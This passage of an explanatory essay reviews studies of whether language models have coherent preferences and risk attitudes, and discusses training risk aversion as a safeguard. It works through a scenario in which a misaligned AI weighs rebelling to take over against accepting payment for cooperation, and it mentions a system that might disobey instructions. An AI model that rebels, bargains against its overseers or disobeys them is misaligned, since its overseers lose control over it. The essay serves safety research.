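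If utilities can depend on anything, any behaviour maximises expected utility under some utility function. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Although this looks like a money pump, it fits a utility function that favours bananas at first, then carrots, then apples. More generally, an observer can always assign a positive utility to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else.

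To make predictions, we have to restrict the utility function. We might assume, for example, that the system cares only about its final sum of money and always prefers more. This rules out paying to go round in a circle, but it barely restricts the system's attitude to risk. The certainty equivalent of the toss for $100 or nothing could still be any amount between the two prizes. To predict whether the system will take the toss or a sure $40, we also need to know how its utility function curves.

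Bales suggests that studying current training methods might help narrow down the likely utility functions. He adds that once we know that much about a system's goals, we may learn more from that knowledge than from the expected-utility model. He would use that model alongside others, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directed behaviour.

### What have tests on language models found?

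In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models have fairly coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. This is the most direct evidence for convergence in current systems. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a version of their method, in which researchers collect 12,500 choices between pairs drawn from 500 items and find the utilities that best fit those choices. The larger the difference between two items' utilities, the more often the fitted model picks the one with the higher utility. A "decisiveness" score measures how far the fitted choices are from an even split, from 0 for a system with no leaning either way to 1 for one that always picks the same item from a given pair.

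*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that such pairwise methods miss a lot of incoherence. The study used 100 ladders, each with seven steps from worse to better, and had models compare the steps with other statements. Across 16 model configurations, preferences showed a statistically significant upward trend in 77 per cent of cases. But they followed the order of the steps strictly in only 59.5 per cent on average, and in as few as 10 per cent for one configuration. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it compared the steps with one another directly, agreeing with the intended order about 98 per cent of the time in one test.

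An agent with preference gaps could produce the same results. It would rank the seven steps correctly, but might have a preference gap between several of them and some other option. Noisy choices could also produce these results, so the experiment is evidence against precise, stable utilities but doesn't show what the agent has instead.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several small models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, on all four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Reasoning also made models more likely to choose the option with the higher average payoff. In one task, models chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was between 5 and 15 per cent above or below that sum. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B almost always took the option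 with the higher average, while the choices of models without reasoning often hardly responded to the difference.

But a change in the prompt could alter this attitude. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer as if it felt fear, it almost never gambled. When they told it to feel anger, it gambled more often, even when the gamble had the lower average payoff. A system like this may satisfy the axioms under each prompt and still have no single attitude to risk.

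Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models that did not reason first, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model chose between investment portfolios, described by their average return and the spread of their returns, and answered with a single letter. The table shows the lowest and highest scores on each test:

| Property | What a perfect score of 1 means | Range |
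|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Its preference changes sides as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Its choices do not go in a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
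| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third option does not change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The last property is sometimes called independence, but it is not the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns mixing lotteries. These experiments therefore don't show whether the models make Allais choices.

All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, GPT-4o would prefer a portfolio with a 5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 10 to one with a 10 per cent return and a standard deviation of 30. The smaller GPT-4o mini would prefer the second portfolio. Both models had perfect or nearly perfect scores for completeness, monotonicity, continuity and transitivity, so these scores alone would not have helped to predict the difference.

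A model's attitude to risk may also depend on whether it can calculate a gamble's average payout. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails, so the average payout is infinite. When the models' answers included some randomness, 26 of the 28 gave finite bids, with a median of $10. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models bid its average payout, about $21.

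The shorter game never pays more than the original, so nobody with a definite preference for more money should pay more for it than for the original. Yet the figures imply that at least 11 models did. Preference gaps could explain this if each game has a wide range of acceptable prices. A simpler explanation is that the models calculate the average payout when it is finite and otherwise give a sum that sounds reasonable.

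### Why a forced choice cannot reveal a gap

Buchanan and Foster's completeness score measures whether a model answers with one of the letters offered. Eight of the 12 models scored above 0.99. But a system with a preference gap could score 1 just by following the instructions, since having to pick A or B does not give it a preference. A low score would not be evidence of a gap either. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it put about a quarter of its probability on answers other than the offered letters.

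A model can choose consistently without having a preference. In the reflexivity test, which used two identical portfolios, nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, which means they nearly always picked the same letter. Their choices depended on where each option appeared in the list. A model with a preference gap between two different portfolios could also choose by position. Buchanan and Foster correct for position in most of their other tests by swapping the options and averaging, but an even split after that correction could mean either indifference or a gap.

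Fitting utilities to many choices has a related problem. Suppose a system always picks $40 over $30, but picks at random between the coin toss and either sum. No set of utilities can reproduce all three results, because the toss would have to be exactly as good as both sums. If we fit the statistical model in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* to equal numbers of each comparison, it treats the lack of a preference as a weak preference with noise. It estimates a 68 per cent chance that the system picks $40 over the toss, the same chance that it picks the toss over $30, and an 83 per cent chance that it picks $40 over $30. The fitted decisiveness score is 0.47, whereas the actual choices would give 0.33.

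Tak and colleagues let models answer "Indifferent" as well as A or B, but offered no answer for options that a model could not rank. The prompt told models not to say that they couldn't rank the options, and the researchers counted any such reply as a violation of completeness. Some of the model reasoning they print shows why the missing answer matters. When Qwen3-8B compared $100 today with $105 tomorrow, it wavered over interest rates, repeatedly wrote that it was unsure, and finally answered "Indifferent". To find out whether it was indifferent, the researchers would have had to raise one of the amounts slightly and ask again. In another case, its reasoning ended by recommending "Indifferent" between $20 and $30 because an AI cannot receive money, but it then chose $30.

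Their tests of continuity and independence are also limited because the prompts told the models to maximise their monetary gain. If a model takes this to mean the highest average payoff, the instruction tells it to be risk-neutral. Their example for independence compares a 67 per cent chance of $30 with a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is better for anyone who wants more money, including someone who makes Allais choices. A real Allais test would leave out the instruction and use options that involve a trade-off, such as those in the common-ratio problem. If Qwen3-4B kept choosing by average payoff, it would take the riskier option both times.

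### A test that could reveal gaps

A better experiment would look for pairs of options that a model doesn't rank reliably, then improve one option in small steps. Suppose the model seems undecided between the coin toss and a sure $36. If it has a settled certainty equivalent of $38 and makes small mistakes, it should pick the sure sum nearly every time once the amount reaches, say, $45. If it is undecided between the utility functions x and √x, it should stay undecided up to $50. The experiment would also have to vary the wording and order of the options, so that a habit of picking the first option doesn't look like a preference.

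Experimenters should also offer separate answers for "equally good" and "I can't rank these", and check that the model uses them correctly. The model should call two identical gambles equally good, as nearly all of Nielsen and Rigotti's human participants did. The answers should also have consequences, because developers may have trained a model to say it has no preferences. For example, "equally good" could let the experimenter swap the options freely, while "I can't rank these" could hand the decision to the user or postpone it with a small penalty.

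*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses part of this approach. It tests whether models recognise that they cannot decide when the evidence supports a probability but a utility needed for the decision is missing. It also replaces the missing utility with irrelevant text, to check that the models are not simply noticing that a prompt looks incomplete. Because the missing values are part of the task, these problems do not test for gaps in a model's own attitude to risk. To test for those, an experimenter would have to give the model all the prizes and probabilities.

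Researchers have some advantages when they test language models instead of people. They can start every question in a new session, so that the model's earlier answers cannot affect the next one. If they have access to the model's internal scores, as Buchanan and Foster did for seven of their models, they can also read the probability of each answer directly. Any remaining inconsistency cannot come from random sampling, but it could come from the wording of the question, so the test with small improvements would still be necessary.

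### Can developers train an attitude to risk?

Developers can already change how models choose between gambles. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale. On portfolio choices held out of training, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. The trained models were also much less sensitive to the order of the options. So an AI system's attitude to risk may depend on what its developers chose to train rather than on any pressure towards a particular attitude.

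In Forethought's proposal, Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill would use such training as a safeguard against AI systems that end up with goals their developers did not intend and might rebel to pursue them. If a system values every unit of resources equally and has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. A sufficiently risk-averse system would accept much less.

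They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and a higher α means more risk aversion. Suppose α is 0.01, rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a failed rebellion leaves the system with nothing. The utility of any enormous fortune is almost exactly 1, so rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperation has an expected utility of

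0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

This exceeds 0.5 when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought therefore gives $394 as the payment needed, which is worth about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future income by 10 per cent a year.

The deal works only if the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would not restrain a system that was almost certain to win. A system that was too risk-averse, with a much higher α, might prefer stealing $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success to earning $394 with a 51 per cent chance of payment. And if a risk-averse system cared directly about human welfare, it might disobey an instruction that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill partly answer this objection by pointing out that the system could spend its pay on making a catastrophe less bad. But they advise against combining this kind of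 risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

They prefer constant absolute risk aversion to other kinds partly because it is easy to reward correctly. Since the system's choices do not depend on its wealth, a trainer can work out the right choice from the gamble alone. For example, if the coefficient of risk aversion, α, is 0.01, a fair coin toss for $100 or nothing is always worth about $38 to the system.

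### Does trained caution carry over to high stakes?

Developers cannot safely train a system by giving it real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to hope that what it learns from small gambles will carry over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this by training models on small prizes and then offering them astronomically large ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", in about 2 per cent of the high-stakes cases. The results after training depended on the method:

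| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| Training on worked answers | about 70% |
| Training on worked answers, including some exact ties | about 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Changing the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models, and the caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. But even with the best methods, Qwen3-8B did not choose the safe option in about three of ten cases. The researchers conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard.

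In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a risk-averse character in words instead. They gave one copy of a model a list of statements such as "I am risk-averse", and trained a second copy to respond the same way without the list. They trained it on open-ended situations and left out the menus of numerical gambles they later used to test it.

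They then changed the form of the test, for example by putting the decision inside a longer task or replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on numerical gambles. On the two Gemma models, the direct methods did at least as well. All four character-trained models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

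An agent with α at 0.01 should prefer the $100 toss to a sure $37, but prefer a sure $39 to the toss. Dhoot and colleagues therefore included gambles close to this switching point, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every one of them. It had learned to avoid risk, but not to the exact degree its trainers wanted. Tests near the switching point could also reveal preference gaps, if the model could report that it was unable to rank the options.

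### Coherence does not choose the attitude

Forethought argues that a system would keep constant absolute risk aversion after reflection, largely because this attitude satisfies all four axioms. A real system could only approximate such preferences, which might leave it open to some exploitation, but switching to another utility function would not remove that problem.

This is a good reply to the objection that such caution is incoherent, but it does not show that a system would stay cautious. Utility functions with α = 0.01 and α = 0.000001 satisfy the same axioms, and so does complete risk neutrality. If further training or a persuasive argument moved the system from one of these attitudes to another, the axioms would give it no reason to move back.

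The payment needed to prevent a rebellion depends heavily on the system's degree of risk aversion, α. It is $394 when α is 0.01 and about $3.94 million when α is 0.000001. A risk-neutral system that assigned the same 51 per cent probability to being paid would have to be offered about 98 per cent of everything it could win by rebelling. All of these systems maximise expected utility, so developers could not tell from that fact alone whether they could afford to pay one.

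It is harder to judge how much to offer a system whose attitude to risk is unsettled. Suppose a system is undecided between α at 0.01 and α at 0.000001. An offer of $394 makes cooperation better than rebellion by the first function, but rebellion is still far better by the second, so the system has no preference between cooperating and rebelling. People could be sure of its cooperation only if they offered enough to make cooperation better by the second, bolder function, which is $3.94 million. If the system filled the gaps in its preferences by always following the more cautious function, it would accept the $394, but if it always followed the bolder one, it would refuse the offer and rebel. It would satisfy all four axioms in either case.
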